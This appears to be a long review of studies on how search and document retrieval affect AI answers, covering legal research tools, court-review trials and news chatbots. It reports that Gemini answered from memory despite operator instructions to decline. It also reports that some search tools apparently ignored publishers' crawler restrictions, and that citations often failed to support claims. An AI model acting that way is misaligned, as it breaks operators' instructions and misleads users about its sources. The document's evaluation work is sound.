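Mistral Small had the same kind of tool and gained almost nothing from it. It was right 38 of the 39 times it searched, but it did not search on 152 news questions, and on 90 of those it chose "not enough information". The prompt may have contributed, since it included an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a fault in the test software.

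The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. More than half the news questions contained a hint such as a year or the word "recent". GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of these questions and 82% of the rest, Grok 4 Fast on 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small on 34% and 2%. Models are therefore more likely to answer from memory when a question about a recent event lacks such a hint.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan warn that for three of the five models, the two conditions differed in pipeline as well as tool access. Gemini, Mistral and Claude answered in one step without search, but with search available they first wrote a free-text answer, which a second call turned into a choice among the options. For Gemini and Mistral, the second call did not include the question. Information could get lost between the steps, and for Claude it probably did, since Claude abstained after 79 of its 124 apparent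 searches. In 31 of those abstentions, its stated reason was that the date was in the future or fictional. The software also recorded a search for Gemini on every question, whether or not one took place. Only GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast answered in one step in both conditions, so only their gains are reasonable estimates of what search contributed. Those gains come from a single run, though, on questions that no person had checked, some of which had faulty answer keys.

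A search that finds nothing useful can make a model less accurate than no search at all. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports an experiment by researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. They used BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long browsing. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly from memory, and Kimi K2.6 answered 25.5%. With a search tool whose index lacked every page that supported the answer, MiniMax M2.5 fell to 8.0% and Kimi K2.6 to 2.3%. All the models tested did worse with this tool than with none. The answers they dropped were often correct, though some organisations would still want a system to drop an answer it cannot confirm. A high BrowseComp score with search on also overstates what the search contributed, because the model may already have known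 many of the answers.

### Memory, search and a supplied document

Models get facts mainly from memory, from a search, or from a document the user provides. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests all three. The memory part has 2,104 short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The search part has 1,884 questions, many of which combine several facts, and gives every model the same search engine. In the document part, models write long answers using only a supplied text of up to 32,000 tokens.

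| Accuracy | Memory | Search | Supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

The memory and search columns use different questions, so subtracting one from the other does not give the effect of search. For the memory part, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all answered wrongly. For the search part, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. They report one direct comparison, made while building the search part. On questions that link two facts, such as "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse?", Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. That gain of eight points is much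 smaller than the 66 points in Do Rosario and colleagues' test, where one document usually held the whole answer.

Comparisons down a column are fairer, and they show that a model can be good at one of the three abilities and weak at another. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly from memory but nearly matched o3 when it could search. o3 did well with search but met the standard on only 36.2% of the tasks with a supplied document. Supplying the document removes the risk that a search will miss it, but the model still has to keep to what the document says. Long answers also leave more room for unsupported statements than a single name or date, which may be why even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed about three in ten of these tasks.

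### Answering from memory when the documents lack the answer

A company may want its assistant to answer only from the company's own documents. If an employee asks something that none of them covers, the search can still return the most similar passages, so the prompt contains text on the same topic but no answer. Unless the prompt or the model's training leads it to abstain, the model answers from memory. If the product then lists the retrieved documents as sources, the answer appears to come from them.

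Do Rosario and colleagues measured how often this happens using the 18 questions whose collected document turned out not to contain the answer. They had not planned these gaps but kept them because any answer had to come from outside the collection. They tested three commercial products on the same 1,000 documents, asking each product every question three times, for 54 trials per product.

| Product | Underlying model | Answered anyway | Answers that were factually right |
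|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini with File Search | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 |
| OpenAI's file search | gpt-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 |

The prompts for the Google and OpenAI products included instructions to rely on the documents and to decline if the answer was not there. Gemini's 33 correct answers therefore broke the operator's instruction, as did the other 20, which were wrong. The 33 still count as successes in an accuracy score, and Gemini had the highest overall accuracy of the three, 96.8%, partly because it almost never declined. In their paper, do Rosario and colleagues expect a product like this to invent more answers when it works with private files, because the model has no memory of their contents. That is plausible, but they tested only public facts.

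All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product answered the fewest of these questions. They disclose this, published their logs, and point out that their own product had not received the instruction to decline. With 18 questions, the difference between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI is too small to mean anything, but the gap between Gemini and the other two is far too large to be chance. The cause of that gap is less clear because the products differ in their models, search software and settings. The logs partly explain it. On questions that the documents did cover, 89% of CustomGPT.ai's abstentions came when its search had returned no citations, whereas Gemini's search attached some text to practically every request, and Gemini answered almost regardless of what that text was.

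Attached sources also did not reliably indicate that an answer was right. On the questions the documents covered, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Gemini's came with retrieved text. These errors made up only about 2% of answers, but a user could not have spotted them by looking for answers without a source.

### Answering from the wrong one of several similar records

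Collections often contain many versions of nearly the same document, such as annual accounts, quarterly filings or successive drafts of a contract. Suppose a user asks for one figure from a government department's 2022 accounts. The accounts for 2021 and 2023 have the same headings and almost the same wording, so a search based on similarity gives all three nearly equal scores and may rank the wrong year first. Even if the 2022 accounts reach the prompt, the others may come with them. The prompt then contains several numbers under the same heading, and the model has to match the year as well as the heading. If it copied the wrong number, a reader who checked the citation would find that number in the cited document, as with the library's outdated closing time.

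Seekr, a company that sells AI systems, separated these steps in a study of US Treasury financial statements. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports the results for two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, on 80 questions.

| What the model received | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
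| Whatever a search of all the statements returned | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The first two rows can be compared directly, because the right statement was in the prompt both times and only the text around it changed. The drop is evidence of confusion after successful retrieval, but it amounts to eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen. Seekr attributes the far larger drop in the last row mostly to the search selecting the wrong record. That row counts only the questions the models answered, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may confuse records less often, but a better model would help little if the search never gave it the right year. Fixing that requires better indexing, for instance with the kind of note Anthropic proposed, which would attach the department and year to each chunk.

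A model may find the right passage but not use it, even when there is no similar record to cause confusion. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu (2026) gave models information about a company, including a disclosed risk, and asked for an investment judgement. Liu kept this information fixed and increased the unrelated text around it from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models could still report the risk accurately when asked about it directly, but its influence on their judgements shrank until it was indistinguishable from noise. More capable models showed the same pattern, but only with more unrelated text. Splitting the material into chunks and summarising each one did not solve the problem, because the summaries dropped the relevant information. Placing a short, structured restatement of the risk next to the request for a decision restored its influence.

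## Legal research tools: product audits and randomised trials

The problem of near-identical documents is severe in law. Two states can regulate the same thing in almost the same words but with different exceptions, and a court decision stays in the database after a higher court has overruled it. Ranking search results by text similarity doesn't show whether a decision is still binding. Lawyers also have to cite an authority for each legal point they make, and judges have punished some who filed briefs citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. So a model's false statement can lead a lawyer to break a professional rule. But the studies in this section measure only whether the work was correct, not whether the systems themselves followed rules.

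By early 2024 the two companies that dominate American legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, were selling RAG as the way to stop language models from inventing law. LexisNexis advertised linked citations that were "100% hallucination-free", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", but neither company published evidence for these claims.

### The 2024 audit of commercial tools

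*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested those promises with 202 questions. The researchers preregistered the questions, filing them publicly before the test so that they could not later select the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exams. Another 70 concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as the year of a case, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into three commercial products, put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval, and graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

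They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. In the earlier library example, a system that correctly answers 6 pm but cites the page on the library's history has hallucinated by this definition. They judged support by legal standards, so a case from the wrong jurisdiction or one later overruled did not count, even if its wording matched. They classed correct answers without citations as "incomplete", together with refusals.

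One exchange with Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis product, shows why the definition matters. The researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. Lexis+ AI cited *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia. The search had probably found it because the plaintiff is called William Luther and the short text uses the word "judge" nine times. The model then followed the question's false premise and presented the decision as Wilgarten's, although its next sentence suggested that a Judge Ellis had written it. The actual author was a Judge Brinkema. The decision was not notable either, since the court never published it and only one unrelated case has cited it. LexisNexis could still call the citation hallucination-free in the narrow sense that it led to a real document. A lawyer would have to read that document to discover that almost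 everything Lexis+ AI had said about it was wrong.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often in the test than any of the three products, at a rate of 43% according to *Trust But Verify*, a guide to AI research for lawyers.

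However, the two Thomson Reuters products answered fewer questions than GPT-4, which gave them fewer chances to hallucinate. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, and it did not fully answer most of the questions. When incomplete answers are excluded, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw each hallucinated in nearly half of their answers, and Lexis+ AI in about a fifth. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters products did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

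The comparison with GPT-4 is also poor evidence about retrieval. GPT-4 was instructed to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which pushes a model without documents towards inventing citations. The commercial products received only the question. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4 too, so comparing those two systems comes closest to testing the same model with and without search. But Thomson Reuters had added its own instructions and checks, which outsiders could not switch off one at a time.

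Differences in answer length complicate the ranking of the products. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A single false statement was enough for an answer to be counted as a hallucination, so longer answers had more chances to fail. HalluHard avoids this problem by counting individual claims.

The products list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the answers and suggest where each hallucination arose. A hallucination could have several causes. Failure to find the most relevant sources contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61% respectively. In one reasoning error, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game *Second Life*,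 but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant company. Ask Practical Law AI answered a question on abortion with a legal standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, although the three articles it cited all discuss the reversal, one of them in its title.

Westlaw's tool also made some claims that came from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. If so, readers have no citation to check for the claims that are most likely to be false. A better checker would reject those claims along with their sources.

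The only Thomson Reuters product in the first version of the audit was Ask Practical Law AI. The company had turned down three requests for access to its main Westlaw tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that the researchers extended the study after critics questioned its method and fairness. Thomson Reuters then provided access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. The results refute the claim that RAG had eliminated hallucinations, but the questions were deliberately hard, so the rates do not estimate how often lawyers met errors in everyday use. All the products have changed since, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test.

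### Fifty states and 1,647 questions

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit, used far more questions of a narrower kind. Each year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend over six months compiling tables of how unemployment insurance differs between states. Two Stanford researchers turned these tables into LaborBench, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a given state may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. The audit used 1,647 of these questions to test the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the laws of all fifty states. It also tested STARA, a research system built around the structure of statutes.

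| | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Standard RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's answered yes far too often. On the food-stamp question, for example, it cited laws on deducting child support, which use similar language but give no power to recover food stamps. Lexis+ AI missed more than two thirds of the laws it should have found. The error counts for Westlaw and STARA imply that the right answer was yes for only about 40% of the questions, so a program that always answered no would have scored about 60%, roughly level with both products. (Afane and colleagues give an accuracy of 50% for always answering yes, which does not fit those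 counts.)

The figure for standard RAG comes from the best system in the earlier study that introduced LaborBench. Afane and colleagues report that system's accuracy as 70% in their abstract but 66% in their table. Westlaw's tool is clearly behind on either figure, but Lexis+ AI is six points behind if the figure is 70% and only two if it is 66%.

Standard RAG picks out a few chunks that resemble the question. STARA splits a state's code into its existing sections and attaches to each one the definitions, cross-references and parent provisions needed to understand it, much as Anthropic's explanatory notes restore context to a chunk. A language model then judges whether each section is relevant to the question. This is thorough but slow. A fifty-state survey of one question takes about 50 minutes, even with four tasks running at once. Both vendors advertise speed, and LexisNexis promises a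 survey within minutes. To keep costs down, the researchers first narrowed the text with keyword filters written for each batch of LaborBench questions. These filters sometimes removed the provision that held the answer. STARA missed 69 cases, 24 of them on two questions where the wording of the law varies widely between states.

STARA used more computation than the commercial tools and had filters tailored to the test, and the earlier study of standard RAG did not include recent models. STARA's lead therefore can't be credited to its treatment of statutes alone. An ablation would be more informative, such as running STARA with the same model but without the attached definitions and cross-references.

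The Westlaw tool also accepts only 300 characters per query, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the explanation that accompanied each question. Lexis+ AI accepts 5,000 characters and received the full text. Westlaw customers face the same limit, so the 58% is a fair description of the product, but some of the errors may be due to vague questions rather than bad searches.

#### Errors in the answer key

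When STARA's answer was yes and the answer in the Department of Labor's tables was no, the researchers read the statute. In 135 of 181 such cases, STARA was right and the government's lawyers had missed a provision. Many of the omissions concerned when a state may excuse someone from repaying benefits they should not have received. Michigan alone had nine missing provisions among 31 questions. Most of STARA's remaining wrong "yes" answers came from misreading the law, often by applying a rule that had expired but remained in the code, so that the cited text supported an out-of-date answer.

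Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, because reviewing hundreds more disagreements would have taken too long. They did check three sample questions for all the systems, and found that 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms were correct, as were 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 and 7 of STARA's 9. The 92% is therefore not comparable with the products' 58% and 64%, which were scored against the uncorrected key.

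The ranking would probably still be the same after a full correction. If about a tenth of Westlaw's 596 apparent false alarms were correct, as in the sample, its accuracy would rise by about four points. Lexis+ AI had only 97, so it would gain at most six points even if all of them were correct, and less if it had also agreed with the government where the government wrongly answered no. Neither tool would come near STARA's uncorrected 83%.

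There are other reasons to treat the 92% as somewhat generous. The researchers did not recheck questions that STARA and the tables both answered "no", so provisions that both missed still count as correct answers. The researchers also included the creators of LaborBench and some people who had helped build STARA. Those who built STARA had an interest in finding that its apparent mistakes were right, although anyone can look up the statutes they cite. Daniel Ho of Stanford is an author of both this study and the 2024 audit, so the two are not fully independent sources of criticism of the vendors.

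A smaller test within the study compared two search options in Lexis+ AI, which lets users ask about all fifty states at once or up to three at a time. On 24 questions about which workers are excluded from unemployment insurance, switching from the fifty-state search to the narrower one changed half the answers and raised accuracy from 66% to 83%. The questions and the product were the same both times, so the scope of the search probably caused the difference, but 24 questions are too few to measure the effect precisely.

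### When the documents are good and the search is not

For *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with the public defenders' office in New Jersey. Experienced defenders gave NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about a chosen set of documents, a small set of relevant briefs and asked it 100 questions. They found problems in 66% of its answers. Some answers contained invented citations or pointed to the wrong place in a source. Others missed legal subtleties, left things out or included irrelevant material.

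That 66% is not comparable with the hallucination rates in the 2024 audit, because it includes answers that were merely incomplete or wordy, and Stammbach and colleagues do not break it down. They also had no version of the system without retrieval for comparison. Still, the figure shows that good documents were not enough to satisfy the people who would have had to rely on the answers.

The office built a search engine over 2,896 of its own appeal briefs and its internal guidance, rather than have a model answer legal questions. The system returns paragraphs from these documents, and a language model writes only a short summary of each case to help the defender decide which brief to open. Of the paragraphs defenders rated, they judged 66% relevant. An irrelevant paragraph wastes a little of their time, but it is easier to spot than an error in a fluent answer.

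Finding the right paragraphs was still difficult. On a public version of the task with 170 real queries, the best of eight standard search models placed only 37% of the relevant paragraphs among its top five results. Queries averaged about three relevant paragraphs each, so the five-result limit was not the main obstacle. Training the search models on existing legal datasets made them worse, because the questions in those datasets, such as bar-exam problems, look little like what defenders type. Training on examples modelled on defenders' real queries helped, as did adding legal reasoning to each query before searching. People also disagreed about relevance. An independent annotator's judgements matched the researchers' only moderately better than chance would predict, mostly because the annotator accepted paragraphs that the researchers thought too loosely related.

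A legal search sometimes requires legal analysis before it begins. Magesh and colleagues tested Ask Practical Law AI with a question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the real issue was negligence. The wording of the question had led the search to the wrong fields of law, and careful writing afterwards could not have fixed that.

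Retrieval quality therefore matters a great deal in law, but these studies don't give a single figure for how much. Better retrieval was essential in the plane-crash case. It would have helped Westlaw's tool much less in 2024, because most of that tool's hallucinations involved misreading documents that often looked relevant. Fan and colleagues found that search made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's answers on law, which also suggests that the benefit of better retrieval can be limited.

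### A randomised trial with 127 law students

Audits measure what a product writes, but a lawyer can correct a draft, ignore it or make it worse. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) instead studied the finished work of 127 students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan. The students did six assignments typical of junior lawyers, such as analysing a complaint or drafting a persuasive letter. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), describes three conditions, which were randomly assigned to each student for each task: Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses RAG; OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model; and no AI.

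LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives detailed results from the working paper. Both tools improved the overall quality of work on four of the six assignments, by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and by 10% to 28% with o1-preview. Neither helped with drafting a non-disclosure agreement. Students also finished five of the six assignments faster, by 14% to 37% with Vincent AI and by 12% to 28% with o1-preview. An earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

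The gains in quality were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Evidence of better accuracy was mixed for both tools. The one clear improvement in accuracy came with o1-preview, on an assignment that required students to analyse a single document supplied with the task. These results give little support to the claim that retrieval makes work more correct. The tool that grounded its answers in legal sources mainly helped students write better, and o1-preview, which came without a legal database, helped them more.

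#### Three hallucinations against eleven

Supporters of legal RAG can point instead to the number of hallucinations in the finished work, which was 3 for assignments completed with Vincent AI and 11 for those completed with o1-preview. Vincent AI's maker, vLex, said in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that its product had hallucinated "significantly less" than OpenAI's model.

The difference is less certain than that wording suggests. Suppose that students did equal amounts of work with each tool and that both tools were equally likely to lead to a hallucination. Each of the 14 hallucinations would then be like a coin toss, landing with one tool or the other. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11, in either direction, is

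p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364) / 2¹⁴ = 940 / 16,384 ≈ 0.06

The four numbers in brackets are how many ways 0, 1, 2 or 3 hallucinations can fall on one side, and doubling covers the same splits with the sides swapped. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only when this probability is below 0.05. The calculation also treats the hallucinations as independent, so the evidence is even weaker if one student copied several invented cases from a single answer.

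The count still favours Vincent AI and is consistent with the idea that a system with real cases in its prompt is less likely to invent them, but it is small and comes from one trial. vLex also claims that Vincent AI produced fewer hallucinations than students working alone. The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* more cautiously reports that students with Vincent AI produced about as many as students without AI.

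Even a much larger difference would not show that retrieval had caused it, because Vincent AI and o1-preview are different products with different underlying models. Vincent AI also supplies ready-made prompts suited to the user's documents and task, and Schwarcz and colleagues could not tell how much these contributed. The trial randomised access to whole products, so it measured only their overall effects. vLex and OpenAI gave the participants free access to the tools but did not fund the research, so the design is a bigger concern than commercial influence.

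### Checking debt cases with highlighted evidence

A newer trial, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), tested a tool built to make checking easy. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which lets the creditor win without a hearing. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year in debt cases, and its lawyers have about four minutes for each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a serious defect should have prevented the judgment. In 10% the amount should have been lower, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct first.

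The researchers worked with the court to build an assistant that checks each case against seven legal requirements. It retrieves pages from the case file and has OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extract the quotations and tables needed to judge a requirement. Ordinary software then looks for each extract in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then uses the remaining extracts to write a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation. The user can click on a citation to see the passage highlighted on its original page. The software check prevents invented quotations, as GopherCite's did, but it can't ensure that the model draws the right conclusion from real quotations.

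For the trial, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. Accuracy was about 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant, a relative gain of 6.0%, and students using it spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

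| Share of decisions that were right | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence of agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
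| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The three largest gains came on requirements where a reviewer must search many pages for a particular date, sum or address. Retrieval with citations suits these tasks because the fact is slow to find but quick to confirm. The case file is also a small, closed collection, averaging about 55 pages, and the search rarely missed the right page during development. An answer about the law of fifty states takes longer to confirm, and the collection to search is much larger.

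This is better evidence of improved correctness than the Vincent AI trial, though for a much narrower task. Some of the most important errors were too rare to measure well. Eleven of the reviews involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment, and students caught nine of these with the assistant and eight without it. The developers tested their own tool, and the participants were students with more time than court staff have, so a trial in the courthouse could find a larger or smaller benefit.

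The table leaves unclear how much the students' own checking contributed. Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were right 88.4% of the time, the assistant alone 92.7%, and students with the assistant 93.7%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from students accepting the recommendations of a more accurate tool. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided, and their one-point advantage over the assistant alone was not statistically significant. Some may have trusted a recommendation because it had a citation, but the website recorded decisions, time and confidence, which do not show how often students opened the citations.

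As with Vincent AI, the students received the recommendation, explanation, quotations and highlighted pages together. Researchers would need another group that saw the same recommendations without citations to measure what the citations added. To test retrieval, they could compare the existing assistant with one that reads the entire file, since 55 pages fit easily into a modern model's prompt. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and others that came closer to separating such features. In it, 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting the important passages cut their time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, but did not make their work more accurate. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

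## News answers: citations, errors and readers' trust

Unlike lawyers, people who ask a chatbot about the news have no professional duty to check its sources. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). An assistant has to search the web to answer questions about this week's news, and most assistants then link to the pages they found.

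### Tracing a quotation to its article

In March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which describes the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's test of eight AI search tools. The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search listed the original article among its first three results. They gave each excerpt to every tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

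Techdirt's *Tow Center Study Again Shows “AI” Sucks At Conveying Accurate News* reports that the tools still gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. They rarely declined to answer when they couldn't find the article, and some invented links or cited copies on other sites. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones.

The test measured only citation, so a tool that can't trace an excerpt may still answer a question about the event correctly. Some of the publishers also ask AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to access their sites, and several tools seemed to ignore that request. Search therefore makes it possible for an assistant to break a rule that a model without search can't break, because that model can't fetch pages.

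### Answers graded by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants on ordinary news questions on a larger scale. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The broadcasters' journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. An inaccuracy counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

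The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. They included claims missing from the cited page, answers without sources, and statements about sources that nobody could verify. Accuracy problems came next, at 20%. The 45% therefore includes answers whose problems were not factual errors. Techdirt mistakenly describes the 51% from an earlier BBC study as the rate of factual errors, but that figure, too, is the share of answers with significant issues of any kind.

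| | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the averages a lot. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant issue and 18% had a significant sourcing issue. But all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers, so Gemini was far worse at sourcing but not at accuracy. The test may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing problems. Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to CBC News" without linking to CBC, and the EBU suspects that it was responding to the request for the broadcaster's sources.

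In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death. In another, it reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The article was real and supported the claim, but it was almost 20 years out of date. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle wrote of "ceremonial citations", which look like research but don't support the claims beside them. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, by tairc, describes an earlier audit of four AI search engines, conducted in 2023 by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, in which only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

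The graders worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for audiences and object to some of the ways AI companies use their journalism. They also didn't grade articles written by people, or answers written with search switched off, so the study can't show whether search made the answers better or worse. The low refusal rate does suggest a drawback to search. The assistants refused only 0.5% of questions, compared with 3% in the earlier BBC study. The EBU also cites a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard attributes this to their adoption of web search, and thinks it contributed to a rise in false answers.

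The share of BBC-graded answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the earlier study to 37%, although the earlier study had used paid versions of some products. A Polish research organisation repeated the international study and presented its results in January 2026. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that the results were close to those from other countries.

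### Same-day news in 2026

Newer systems do much better on narrow factual questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems over two weeks in February 2026. Each day a model wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in six languages, producing 2,100 questions in all. The researchers told the systems to cite any sources they used.

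| | Correct | Answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

When the researchers removed the options in a one-day check, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. The EBU's journalists also judged whole answers by several criteria, so we can't tell from the two studies how much the products improved in between.

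Systems that cited more often were not clearly more accurate. The correlation between the rankings for citation frequency and accuracy was 0.31, but with only six systems it would have had to reach about 0.9 to be statistically significant. A better test would compare cited and uncited answers from the same system.

Suzgun and colleagues had three models sort the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of cases, the search found nothing useful. In another 33%, it found a page on the right topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but the systems drew on English pages that gave 10% to 12%. The researchers counted this as an error because the question was about the article's figure, though 10% to 12% may be defensible. A reader who opened the citation would have found the system's answer confirmed. Misreading the right page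 caused only 3% of the errors, whereas faulty reasoning contributed to most of the hallucinations by Westlaw's tool in 2024.

The systems also made errors when the question itself contained a mistake, as Lexis+ AI did when it accepted the invented Judge Wilgarten as real. Models that had answered 88% to 96% of normal questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% correctly when the researchers added a subtle false premise.

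### Do stronger citations hide more errors?

A May 2026 study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, seems to show that chatbot answers with stronger-looking citations are less accurate. *Introducing NewsBench* covers 3,136 prompts on politics, the economy, health and other subjects, and 12,542 answers from four chatbots. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the company claimed that the answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were the most likely to contain buried errors.

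Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, co-founded Forum AI in 2025 and runs it. The company graded the answers with its own AI model, which it had adjusted until the model's judgements matched an expert panel's 86% of the time. The 14% disagreement rate is high compared with the 9% of ChatGPT's answers in which the model found errors. That disagreement would not by itself explain the gap between ChatGPT and Claude, unless the model graded one product's style of answer more harshly.

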